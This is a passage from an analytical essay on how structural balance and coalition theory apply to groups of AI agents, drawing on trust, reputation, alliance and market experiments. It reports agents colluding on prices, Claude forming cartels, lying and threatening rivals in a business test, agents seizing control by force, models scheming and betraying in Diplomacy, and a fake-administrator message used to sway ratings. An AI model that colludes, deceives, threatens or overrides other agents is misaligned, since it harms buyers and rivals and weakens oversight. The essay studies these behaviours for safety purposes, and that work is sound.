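| Each honest agent with each liar | negative | negative |
| L1–L2 | positive | negative |

The two cases differ only in the link between the liars, L1 and L2. If signs record goals, the camps are {H1, H2} and {L1, L2}. If signs record reliability, each liar knows that the other lies, so they distrust each other and the camps are {H1, H2}, {L1} and {L2}. When signs record reliability, the honest agents form one trusted group and each liar is in a camp of its own, however many agents there are.

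The reliability network has the same signs as the example of A, B, M and R in which M and R are enemies, so it is only weakly balanced. Standard balance theory predicts that M and R will form a positive link because both have negative links with A. When signs are learned from reliability, however, M and R would have a positive link only if both were reliable, regardless of their shared conflict with A.

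The requirement of mutual trust matters here because L1 may well trust H1, whose reports are true. With one-way links, everybody trusts the honest agents and nobody trusts the liars, which fits the ranking of status theory. If a pair counted as friends whenever either trusted the other, all four links between honest agents and liars would become positive. Each triad containing both liars would then have exactly one negative link, and the network would not even be weakly balanced.

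The derivation also assumes that liars lie to everyone. Two liars that deceive only outsiders have good reason to trust each other, and the network splits into two camps, as it does with goals. If a company finds two dishonest agents, a positive link between them therefore suggests that they are working together.

Mistakes quickly blur the pattern. Say each agent judges each of the others correctly with probability q, independently. All six links then have the predicted sign with probability

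q² × (1 − q(1 − q))⁴ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

The three factors cover the honest pair, the four mixed pairs and the pair of liars. The whole pattern appears only 55% of the time at q = 0.9, and 89% of the time at q = 0.98.

### How well agents recognize a liar

Anthropic tested whether its models learn which sources are reliable from contradictions between their reports. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

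As the dishonest scout lied more often, accuracy on the routing task fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic also compared the models with a listener that trusts every report and an ideal one that ignores the dishonest scout. Newer models closed more of the gap between these two listeners.

The test scores only a model's decisions, so a model could do well by comparing the reports afresh each time, without forming a lasting opinion of any scout. There was also only one liar, so the test can't show how two liars would regard each other.

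Another of Anthropic's experiments penalized agents for trusting each other too little. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and only individual members knew the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

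An agent that distrusts whoever contradicts the majority would catch the lying scout, but it would also dismiss a colleague who holds the decisive fact. Anthropic warns that making models more skeptical in general would lead them to accept fewer false reports but reject more true ones. In a signed network, the other agents can therefore come to distrust an honest agent as they do the liars, because it knew something they did not.

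### Accurate trust that agents did not use

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* followed trust over a longer period. Five agents negotiated a project in each of 20 games, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent, the saboteur, secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. Each agent's trust in each of the others started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents updated these scores after every game. In the main setting, by the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5 to 100% of assessments.

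But the lowest score is not necessarily a negative one. If the starting score of 0.5 represents a stranger, the sign of the link to the saboteur depended on how the agents turned conduct into a score:

| Model and method | Trust in the saboteur | Implied sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, using its own criteria | 0.19 to 0.20 | negative |
| Gemini or Grok 4.1 Fast, using a fixed rubric | 0.39 to 0.48 | slightly negative |
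| Gemini or Grok, with a formula applied to counts of good and bad conduct | 0.42 to 0.51 | close to none |
| Grok, using its own criteria and no advice on using the scores | 0.62 | positive |

Grok could therefore identify the least trustworthy agent while still trusting it more than a stranger. A researcher who recorded only signs would have missed what Grok had learned. Gemini's use of the rubric had a different problem. When it voted on a proposal from an agent it distrusted, that agent was usually honest and had simply bargained hard.

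Agents did act on their scores, accepting proposals from those they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than proposals from those they distrusted, depending on the model and method. But without advice on how to use their scores, they did not reach significantly more agreements than agents that kept no scores. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* traces many of the failures to honest agents overlooking that their own vote was decisive. A deal could survive one rejection but not two, and the saboteur's rejection was predictable, so a rejection from one honest agent would block it. Honest agents that cast this second rejection usually knew who the saboteur was, but their reasoning recognized the effect of their vote in only 0.8% of cases.

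In one of the two settings, giving Grok explicit advice while keeping the scores it had already formed raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The gains in the other setting were smaller and could have been due to chance. Random scores with the same advice produced no significant gain over no scores, so the improvement depended on the information in the scores. Gemini formed the most accurate trust but benefited much less.

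Even accurate signs don't guarantee that agents on the same side will act together. The four honest agents had enough votes to pass a deal without the saboteur, and every game had at least one deal that all four could accept, but they failed to agree in roughly half of the games.

### Gossip brings third parties back

An agent in a large group sees little of what the others do, so it has to rely on what it hears about them. The theory of *indirect reciprocity* describes groups in which agents help those with a good reputation, even if they will never meet again. A reputation rule determines how an observer judges an agent that gives or refuses help.

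One well-known rule, *Stern Judging*, approves of helping good agents and refusing bad ones. Suppose that M watches R decide whether to help A:

| M's opinion of A | If R helps A | If R refuses |
|---|---|---|
| good | M thinks well of R | M thinks badly of R |
| bad | M thinks badly of R | M thinks well of R |

R helps A exactly when R thinks well of A. If x_MR is M's opinion of R, with +1 for good and −1 for bad, the rule therefore becomes

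new x_MR = x_MA × x_RA

An agent that only wanted to reward good conduct would end up following Heider's rule and treating the enemy of an enemy as a friend.

In *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs*, Bae, Shimada and Baek (2024) prove that under Stern Judging, opinions stop changing only when the network is balanced. They then add rare errors of judgment, each of which can move at most one agent to the other camp. Every such move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run all balanced divisions are equally likely. Ten agents have 512 balanced divisions, and in only one of them is everyone friends. In about two thirds of them, the agents split five to five or six to four.

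No agent in this model is more honest than any other, so the camps are a matter of luck. They also differ from the camps under constrained triad dynamics, where two agents consult everyone they both know, so the others can correct a single mistake before it spreads. Under Stern Judging, each judgment depends on one recipient, so a mistake is more likely to last.

Small changes to the rule have large effects, as Bae and two colleagues showed in their papers of 2024 and 2025:

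| Rule | Difference from Stern Judging | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | none | two camps of similar size |
| L4 | a good agent that helps a bad one stays good | one friendly group, if it has about ten members or more |
| Judging | a bad agent that refuses a bad one stays bad | one large camp and many small ones |

Under the Judging rule, the enemy of an enemy need not be a friend, and opinions settle if and only if the network is weakly balanced. The result looks much like the reliability network, with its trusted group and isolated liars. But here too everyone follows the same rule, so an agent can be isolated without having behaved any worse than the others. An observer would need to know how the agents behaved, not just how they are linked, to tell the two cases apart.

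L4 can work even if agents apply it only occasionally. Le, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad*, simulated two ways of introducing it. When every agent used L4's exception with a small probability, the group became friendly as long as that probability was well above one divided by the number of agents. When some agents always used the exception and the rest never did, the group stayed split into two camps unless nearly every agent used it. According to their fitted formula, if 20 of 40 agents always use it, the camps have about 31 and 9 members on average. A company that controls all its agents' instructions could therefore do more to end a split by making every agent a little more lenient than by making half of them completely lenient.

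All these results assume that everyone sees every interaction and has an opinion of everyone else. If links are missing at random, the time to reach balance under Stern Judging can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

Language model agents use gossip to decide whom to help. In an experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one agent could help another at a loss to itself, and no pair met twice. The second agent then told the whole group how the first had behaved. When the game had no fixed end, o4-mini helped 0% of the time without gossip and 98% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from 0% to 100%. Other models gained less. Qwen3-235B, for example, reached 69%.

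Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that praised each other, spread false criticism of the rest and never helped anybody. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, because they checked the gossip against their own experience. The pair is a practical example of the problem with L1 and L2. The two would appear as friends in a network built from their gossip but not in one built from their conduct, since they never help each other.

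The experiment does not show whether gossip would divide language models into camps. Most of the models praised agents that helped, and the reasoning models mainly criticized those that refused. But the counts of praise and criticism do not distinguish help for a trusted agent from help for a distrusted one, and that distinction separates L4, which leads to a single friendly group, from Stern Judging, which leads to two camps.

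### Learning alliances from reward

Agents can also learn whom to side with by trial and error. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies three-player games in which one player's gain is always a loss for the others. In 54% of 1,000 randomly generated games, there was a fixed strategy for one player that left the other two better off if they cooperated, but tempted each of them not to.

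In their game *Matching*, each player chooses 0 or 1, and a player whose choice differs from those of the other two gets nothing. The other two share one point. If all three choose the same, each gets a third. Suppose that a stubborn player always chooses 0. The other two can then form an alliance by both choosing 1, which gives them half a point each. But for either of them, the payoffs are:

| Own choice | If the partner chooses 1 | If the partner chooses 0 |
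|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Choosing 0 is never worse and sometimes better. In the simulations of Hughes and colleagues, both learners ended up copying the stubborn player and earned a third each, unless they started in the alliance. They had a common opponent and could have profited by joining forces, but standard reinforcement learning did not make them allies. This counts against the idea that reward alone will turn the enemy of an enemy into a friend.

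Hughes and colleagues then let agents make contracts with each other about their actions. In a simple model of economic competition, agents with contracts did better than agents without them. The contracts gave two agents a way to change their behavior together, which the reward had not done.

More recent methods try to get cooperation without contracts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with many different partners. The agents learned to infer during a game what kind of partner they had and adapt to it, and this training led to cooperation. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) proposes an algorithm in which agents learn trust in competitive games only from their own rewards.

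Reputation makes learning from reward harder, because an agent's action changes what observers think of it, which changes how strangers treat it much later. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed one learner in groups that judged helpers by rules such as Stern Judging. Whenever success required treating others differently from one another, a learner trained with standard methods ended up treating everyone alike. With the researchers' own method, the learner models how the others judge and act, then works out how each choice would affect its later rewards. This learner earned 99% of the reward available under full cooperation.

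A network could look balanced even if every agent treated all others alike, as with chat models that approve of everyone. Lin and colleagues' more successful learner distinguished between agents, but it joined a group whose rules did not change. It is not known whether a whole group of such learners would form camps. The learner also chose what to say about others to increase its own reward, so the opinions it announced may have differed from its real ones.

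Shared reward can create groups that are detectable from the agents' internal states. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) trained twelve agents in three groups of four and rewarded the members of each group for choosing the same action. They then measured how much one agent's internal state revealed about another's, and recovered the groups from these measurements. The method did not classify agents as a coalition when they only behaved alike.

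This could help a company detect groups before they act. But Berg and colleagues caution that agents can also have related internal states because they receive the same input, as the members of each group did here. The measure is also never negative, so two rivals that watch each other closely could appear as strongly connected as two allies. The company would still have to find out which they were.

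### Signs between answers

A signed network can also describe what agents say instead of how they regard each other. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, built a system called SIGMA that combines answers from several language models. It works in five steps:

1. Up to three responses answer a question independently. If all the answers agree, SIGMA returns the first response.
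2. Otherwise, a model labels each pair of responses as supporting each other, contradicting each other or uncertain.
3. SIGMA rechecks one pair, giving priority to pairs with different answers, uncertain labels or a place in an unbalanced triad. If the second label differs from the first, the pair becomes uncertain.
4. It groups the responses so that as little support as possible runs between groups and as little contradiction as possible lies within them. One group then challenges another.
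5. A model chooses the final answer from the evidence, without treating a larger group as more likely to be right.

SIGMA averaged 89.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for the best earlier method. In separate tests, accuracy generally fell when He and colleagues removed contradictions or rechecks from the system.

These gains don't support balance theory. Three responses form only one triad. If it is unbalanced, all three pairs get the same extra priority, so the balance test cannot affect which pair SIGMA rechecks. The test also counts three mutually contradictory answers as unbalanced, although three answers to a multiple-choice question can all contradict one another without any inconsistency in the pattern. SIGMA's grouping step allows for this because, like weak balance, it permits any number of groups.

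He et al. deliberately attach signs to responses rather than to agents. A contradiction doesn't show which agent is unreliable, and the same two agents may support each other on the next question. Two responses can also support each other and both be wrong, as in one of their examples, where the third response was right.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to support each other's errors. When Anthropic had 30 such agents start work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, its agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their histories and models will differ, but still to behave more alike than people would.

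Copies with similar experience will therefore tend to learn the same signs. Suppose that three monitors each misjudge a worker 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the monitors are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single monitor. Using different models would help, though a monitor may then rate models from its own family too highly.

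Shared mistakes are also harder to see in the network. If H1 wrongly distrusts H2 while both have mutual trust with a third honest agent, the triad has one negative link and is therefore unbalanced, which is a sign that something may be wrong. But if ten copies trust each other and all wrongly distrust the same honest worker, the network is balanced, with the worker alone in one camp and the copies in the other.

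## Balanced divisions and stable coalitions among rivals

A group of AI agents can reach a balanced division and later leave it. The argument's fifth premise is that the group will stay, because a balanced division is a stable coalition, meaning that no member or subgroup can gain by leaving. Once payoffs are added to the signs, this premise can fail with only three rivals.

### A prize that any two can take

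Suppose that rivals R1, R2 and R3 share 120 hours of computing time, and that any two of them can decide by majority vote how to divide it. R1 and R2 form a coalition and take 60 hours each. Their link is positive and both their links to R3 are negative, so the triad is balanced. R3 then offers R1 a split of 70 hours for R1 and 50 for R3. Both gain, so R1 changes sides. R2 now has nothing, and can win R3 over by offering it 60.

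Every division in this sequence has two camps and is balanced, but none lasts. One of the two partners always has 60 hours or less, so the excluded rival can offer that partner more and still keep some hours for itself.

Cooperative game theory has a precise test for this kind of stability. A cooperative game gives each group a value, the amount its members can secure together whatever the others do. A way of sharing the total is in the *core* if every group already gets at least its own value. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three shares, the core of this game requires:

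- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 120
- x₁ + x₃ ≥ 120
- x₂ + x₃ ≥ 120

Adding the three lines counts each share twice, so the shares must come to at least 180 hours. There are only 120, so the core is empty. Three friends with 40 hours each fail the test because any two could take 60. Three mutual enemies fail it too, since any two would gain by joining up. All five weakly balanced patterns for three agents are therefore unstable in this game. (Confusingly, game theorists call a game "balanced" when its core is not empty, which has nothing to do with signs.)

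Cooperation can last with other numbers. If leaving out one rival wastes some of the computing time, so that two of them can secure only 70 hours, equal shares still give every pair 80 and nobody can do better by leaving. The core is empty if a pair can secure more than 80 hours, two thirds of the total, but below that limit a single friendly group can be stable.

Among three interchangeable agents that can freely transfer gains to each other, an alliance of two against one is never stable if it brings its members any gain, because the excluded agent can always offer one of them a better deal. Such an alliance can last if the agents differ. For example, if R3 could secure only 50 hours with either of the others, R1 and R2 can keep 60 each because R3 cannot offer either of them more. A large enough penalty for breaking the alliance would also make it stable. In the original game, R1 and R3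 together gain 60 hours when R1 changes sides, so the penalty would have to make them lose at least 60 hours between them, half of the prize.

### Landscape theory and the Second World War

In 1993, the political scientists Robert Axelrod and D. Scott Bennett proposed a way to predict alliances without any prize to divide. In their *landscape theory*, each country i has a size s_i, and each pair of countries has a propensity p_ij, which is positive if the two tend to get along and negative if they don't. Every division into two camps then has an energy:

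E = Σ s_i s_j p_ij d_ij

The sum runs over all pairs. The distance d_ij is 0 for two countries in the same camp and 1 for two in different camps, so separating friends raises the energy and separating enemies lowers it. The theory predicts divisions with low energy. If all countries are the same size and every propensity is +1 or −1, the lowest-energy division has the fewest misplaced links, so minimizing energy in landscape theory is the same as calculating the frustration index.

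Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on 17 European countries in the Second World War, which can be divided into two camps in 65,536 ways. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* explains that they calculated the energy of every division instead of simulating how countries would move. Only two divisions were local minima, in which no single country could lower the energy by changing sides. One of them closely matched the Allies and the Axis. If they had simulated the moves, the countries would always have ended in one of these two divisions, depending on the starting point.

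The method put Portugal, which was neutral in the war, on the side of the Axis. Hatamian's *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* shows that either adding a neutral camp or accounting for how far apart the countries are moves Portugal out of the Axis. The continuous model of Marvel and colleagues had also put Portugal on the wrong side. The overall match is impressive, but it covers a single war, and the original theory could only have predicted two camps.

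A local minimum is also not necessarily a stable coalition, because it only rules out gains from one member moving at a time. Suppose that A and B are close friends, with a propensity of 3, and so are C and D, while each of the four links between the pairs is mildly hostile, at −1. If all four share a camp, A would not leave alone, because it would lose 3 by leaving B and gain only 2 by getting away from C and D. But A and B would both gain by leaving together.

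Landscape theory predicts that two of three equally hostile rivals of the same size will ally against the third. Every such alliance has the same energy, so either partner could change sides without being worse off. In the theory neither has a reason to switch, but the smallest offer from the excluded rival would provide one. If the rivalries differ in strength, the two agents with the mildest rivalry ally, as in the model in which the weakest link changes sign. A large enough offer could still break up their alliance, but the theory cannot represent offers because it treats propensities as fixed inputs.

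### Choosing friends and enemies for gain

Premise 5 does hold for agents that want only consistency. Suppose that every pair has a link and that each agent tries to belong to as few unbalanced triads as possible. In an unbalanced network, take the agent that belongs to the most unbalanced triads, and a second agent that shares at least one of those triads with it. If the first befriends the second and copies all its signs, every triad that contains both becomes balanced, and the first agent's other triads become copies of the second's. The first agent now belongs to fewer unbalanced triads than before. So some agent in an unbalanced network can always improve its position, if the agents it wants to befriend accept. In a balanced network, no agent or group can improve its position.

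Jamming also depends heavily on changing one link at a time. In the jammed group of three monitors, three workers and three rivals, one rival could reduce imbalance by joining the monitors and breaking with the other two rivals in the same move.

AI agents with assigned goals want more than consistency, however. Hiller (2017), in *Friends and enemies*, gives agents a material reason to choose sides. Each agent decides whom to treat as a friend and whom as an enemy. A friendship needs both sides, but one side is enough to start a conflict. An agent's strength n_i is its own strength plus that of its friends, and stronger agents take payoffs from weaker enemies. Agent i receives

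u_i = Σ f(n_i, n_j) − εe_i − κc_i

The sum runs over i's enemies. The function f is the amount that i takes from j, which is negative if j is stronger and grows as i gets stronger or j gets weaker. Agent i loses ε for each of the e_i conflicts it starts and κ for each of the c_i conflicts it is in. Friendship brings no direct payoff, so agents make friends only to fight better or to avoid fights.

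Hiller proves that every Nash equilibrium in this model is weakly balanced. (In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choices.) The main reason is again that agents can gain by copying each other's choices. Suppose two strong friends pick different victims, and each is on good terms with the other's victim. If one copies the other's choices, they share a victim that has lost a friend, so they can take more from it. The result depends on this incentive to gang up. When winning a conflict always brings the same amount, however weak the loser, Hiller finds equilibria that are not balanced.

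A Nash equilibrium only protects a division against single agents, but a stable coalition must also survive when several agents act together. If all agents have the same strength of their own, Hiller proves that only one kind of division can pass this stricter test, with everyone allied against a single agent. Sometimes even that fails. One of Hiller's examples has five agents, with ε = 1, κ = 0 and the following gains for the stronger side of a conflict:

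- f(4,1) = 4
- f(4,2) = f(3,1) = 3
- f(3,2) = 2
- f(4,3) = f(2,1) = 1

Hiller uses it to show that three of the four allies would gain by turning on the fourth. Following the payoffs further leads in a circle:

| Division | Payoff to each of the strongest agents | Payoffs to the others | Who gains from the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four against one | 3 | −16 | three of the four, by turning on the fourth |
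| Three, one and one | 4 | −10 and −9 | the two outcasts, by making peace |
| Three against two | 2 | −6 each | the three and one of the pair, by joining against the other |
| Four against one | 3 | −16 | the circle starts again |

Everyone who takes part in a move gains from it, but the moves form a circle and the members keep changing sides. The network is weakly balanced at every stage, so measuring balance at any one point would not show that the coalitions are unstable.

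With three identical agents, Hiller's model has two kinds of equilibrium: all three are friends, or two ally against one. Hostility among all three can't last, because equals who fight lose something and gain nothing. Unlike in the game with 120 hours, an alliance of two also passes the stricter test, because friends in Hiller's model can't pay each other. R3 can offer R1 a place in a new alliance, but that place would be worth no more than the one R1 already has. AI agents that can transfer money or computing time are closer to the majority game, where the excluded rival can always offer one of the allies more.

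Hiller's agents also produce nothing together, so a single friendly group earns zero. Gains from working together can change which alliances last. Vaccario and colleagues describe a model by Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei in which countries form alliances and can attack each other. In that model, no network of alliances is both stable and free of war unless trade makes attacking a partner costly. Rival AI agents that buy services from each other might have a similar reason not to attack, though neither model was built for AI agents.

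### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic's experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite one program in different languages comes closest to putting these predictions to a test. Each agent had its own machine and access to a fourth, which held the program. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time, and sorted the results into four outcomes:

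| Outcome | What happened | What it means for balance |
|---|---|---|
| Force | one agent locked the others out | depends on how the two excluded agents regarded each other |
| Passivity | all but one agent refused to continue | hostile links may have turned into missing ones |
| Truce | all three agreed on a resolution | probably one friendly group, which is balanced |
| Not settled | the conflict was still going on | three mutual enemies, weakly balanced only |

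Under strong balance, three-way hostility is unbalanced and should give way to an alliance of two against one. That alliance is balanced, so the pressure to change should end there. A truce among all three would take two more changes of sign, and the first would make the triad unbalanced again. Under weak balance, all three can stay hostile.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. The unsettled runs are compatible with weak balance, although four hours is too short to show that hostility would last. The truces don't fit the idea that agents stop at the first balanced pattern they reach, unless all three made peace at the same moment.

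The four totals don't show how often two agents allied against the third, because Anthropic has no category for such alliances. If two agents had worked together to lock out the third, the run would probably have counted as "force", and if they had tried and failed, it would have counted as "not settled". The agents' messages and actions might show whether such alliances formed.

Coalitions were also likely to be rare because two agents that defeated the third would still have had to fight over which language to use. An alliance removed a competitor but left its members with nothing to share. Some Mythos 5 agents got around this by agreeing to compare how well the versions performed and keep the winner. This contest gave each agent a chance at a prize they couldn't divide, but the chances weren't equal. The agent working in Rust reasoned privately that it would probably win on measures that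 looked neutral, and it did. The other two gave up their own instructions and accepted the result.

Anthropic attributes the truces to agents realizing that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. If so, the signs changed because each agent understood its rivals better, and no third party was needed. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force, then reversed its actions and negotiated. Neither the signs nor the payoffs in Hiller's model would lead us to expect a winner to give up its position.

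The three agents faced the same conflict in every run, yet one model nearly always made peace and others seldom did. Structural balance theory has no term for this difference. Anthropic also found that peacemaking didn't simply improve with other abilities, since Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving anything.

A version with a divisible prize would test premise 5 more directly. Three agents could bargain over computing time, and researchers could vary how much two of them can secure together in each run. If strong balance alone made coalitions stable, an alliance of two should last regardless of that amount. The core predicts that agents who can pay each other will settle on a three-way deal when a pair can secure less than two thirds of the total, and will have no stable arrangement when a pair can secure more. If payments are impossible, Hiller's model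 suggests that an alliance of two may last. Researchers would need to record every pairwise relation over time, not just the final outcome.

### Sellers that agreed on prices

Competing agents can also become allies without any conflict. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

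If each agreement between sellers counts as a positive link, the sellers form one friendly group, which is balanced under both versions of the theory. Their agreements also raise the prices buyers pay. The network stays balanced if buyers' agents are added that are friends with each other and at odds with every seller, because it then has two opposing camps. Buyers would prefer a market in which sellers all try to undercut each other, but three such sellers are mutual enemies, which is unbalanced under strong balance. Designing a market to be as balanced as possible could therefore produce a cartel.

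Whether the cartel lasts depends on the payoffs. Suppose the wholesale price is $10 and buyers want 120 units at up to $15 each. If three sellers all charge $15, each sells 40 units and makes $200 per round. A seller that charges a cent less than the others sells all 120 and makes almost $600, so no agreement would be safe if there were only one round.

Now suppose the market continues to another round with probability q, and undercutting ends the cartel for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 200/(1 − q) on average, and breaking it is worth about 600, so the agreement holds if q is at least 2/3. With n sellers, q must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 7/8 for eight sellers. The signs are the same in all these cases, but the agreement is stable in only some of them.

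Identical prices are also weak evidence of trust. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so they may post the same price without relying on each other to keep it. A cartel of copies also might not split into camps when it failed. If all the copies defected at once, as Anthropic's agents did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, trust between every pair would turn to distrust.

Training can make collusion more likely. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to hold its own against adversarial agents, Claude began to form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. It also lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of that training and other training aimed at business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when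 Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation may lead to more conflict, while training them to cooperate may lead to more collusion. Agents have also coordinated without permission in several real incidents over the past year.

Balance can harm people outside a group in other ways. Vaccario and colleagues report that Wikipedia articles tended to be worse when relations among their editors were more balanced. Editors in supportive and hostile camps judged changes by who made them instead of by their merit.

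### Alliances in games between language models

Games that reward alliances give agents more chances to form, keep and break them, but some games fix the alliances in advance. In *The Traitors* (2025), a secret minority of language model agents, the traitors, knows who is on which side and can talk in private. Each night the traitors eliminate one of the other agents, and each day everyone votes to remove a suspect. If signs record assigned goals, the network has two camps from the start, but most players don't know who is in which camp. The traitors' alliance provides little evidence about premise 5 because they never chose it.

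*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game, modeled on the television show *Survivor*, in which players choose their allies. In each round, agents with anonymous names talk privately in pairs, make speeches and vote one agent out. The game starts with seven agents. After five rounds, two are left, and the five eliminated agents choose the winner. When three remain, any two can vote out the third, as in the majority game. No alliance can last to the end, because there is only one winner, but an agent that betrays an ally may lose a vote later.

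In 999 games with 49 models, eliminated agents were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than agents from other providers were. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7 to 11.8 points. The preference was clear only for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, and each could have been due to chance.

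This resembles the bias of graders toward their own family, but it is a tendency rather than a camp. It also isn't a coalition in the game-theoretic sense, because the voters had already lost and stood to gain nothing from the result. Names were anonymous, so a voter would have had to recognize its relatives by how they wrote or reasoned, or else have liked arguments similar to its own.

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, whereas seven equally skilled players would win 14% each. Six weaker players could have voted it out early by joining forces, so either they seldom tried or they couldn't tell which player was the strongest. Murphy published the private conversations, votes and stated reasons, so researchers could follow each alliance from round to round.

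Alliances and betrayals have long been part of Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War. Seven players negotiate and then submit their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to their promises. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that ordinary language models can play. After each negotiation, each agent rates its relationship with every other power from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally). The models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without any special training.

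The more military units a power had, the worse the others typically rated it. They were responding to the power's own strength, so their ratings could fall without any change in how it treated third parties. In Diplomacy a power that grows large enough wins the game, so its neighbors have reason to stop it while they can. In Hiller's model the opposite happens, and agents target weaker agents.

OpenAI's o3 was an exception, since it stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take territory from allies. To check, they had o3 and another strong model, Kimi-K2, play without negotiation. Their scoring system gives points for survival, territory and early victory. With negotiation, o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Without negotiation, it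 led by 3.1 points. If their explanation is right, o3 kept to alliances that it would have gained by leaving. Such a coalition may last because of the model's habits, even when a member has something to gain by leaving. The evidence is thin, since it compares only two models over a small number of games.

Another of their experiments began with all six other powers treating Turkey as an enemy, the only kind of division that can pass Hiller's stricter test. Duffy and colleagues gave Turkey one phase of negotiations to improve its relations and told it which method to use. In 20 trials of each method, lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these but shifted the ratings more than twice as much.

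Words alone could therefore weaken a division of all against one, although nobody's position on the board had changed. However, the same small model, Mistral-Small, played all six of the other powers, and a stronger one might be harder to persuade. Duffy and colleagues also counted any improvement as a success, including a change from "enemy" to "unfriendly", which leaves the sign negative. They recorded stated relations, and a power that calls Turkey a friend may still attack it on the next move.

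The same ratings could test premise 5 in full games. Seven powers form 35 triads, and each game records both the ratings and the moves. Researchers could check whether alliances in balanced triads last longer than others, and then whether the difference remains among alliances that were equally profitable to break. If it disappears, the payoffs kept the alliances together, and the signs only indicated which powers were allied.
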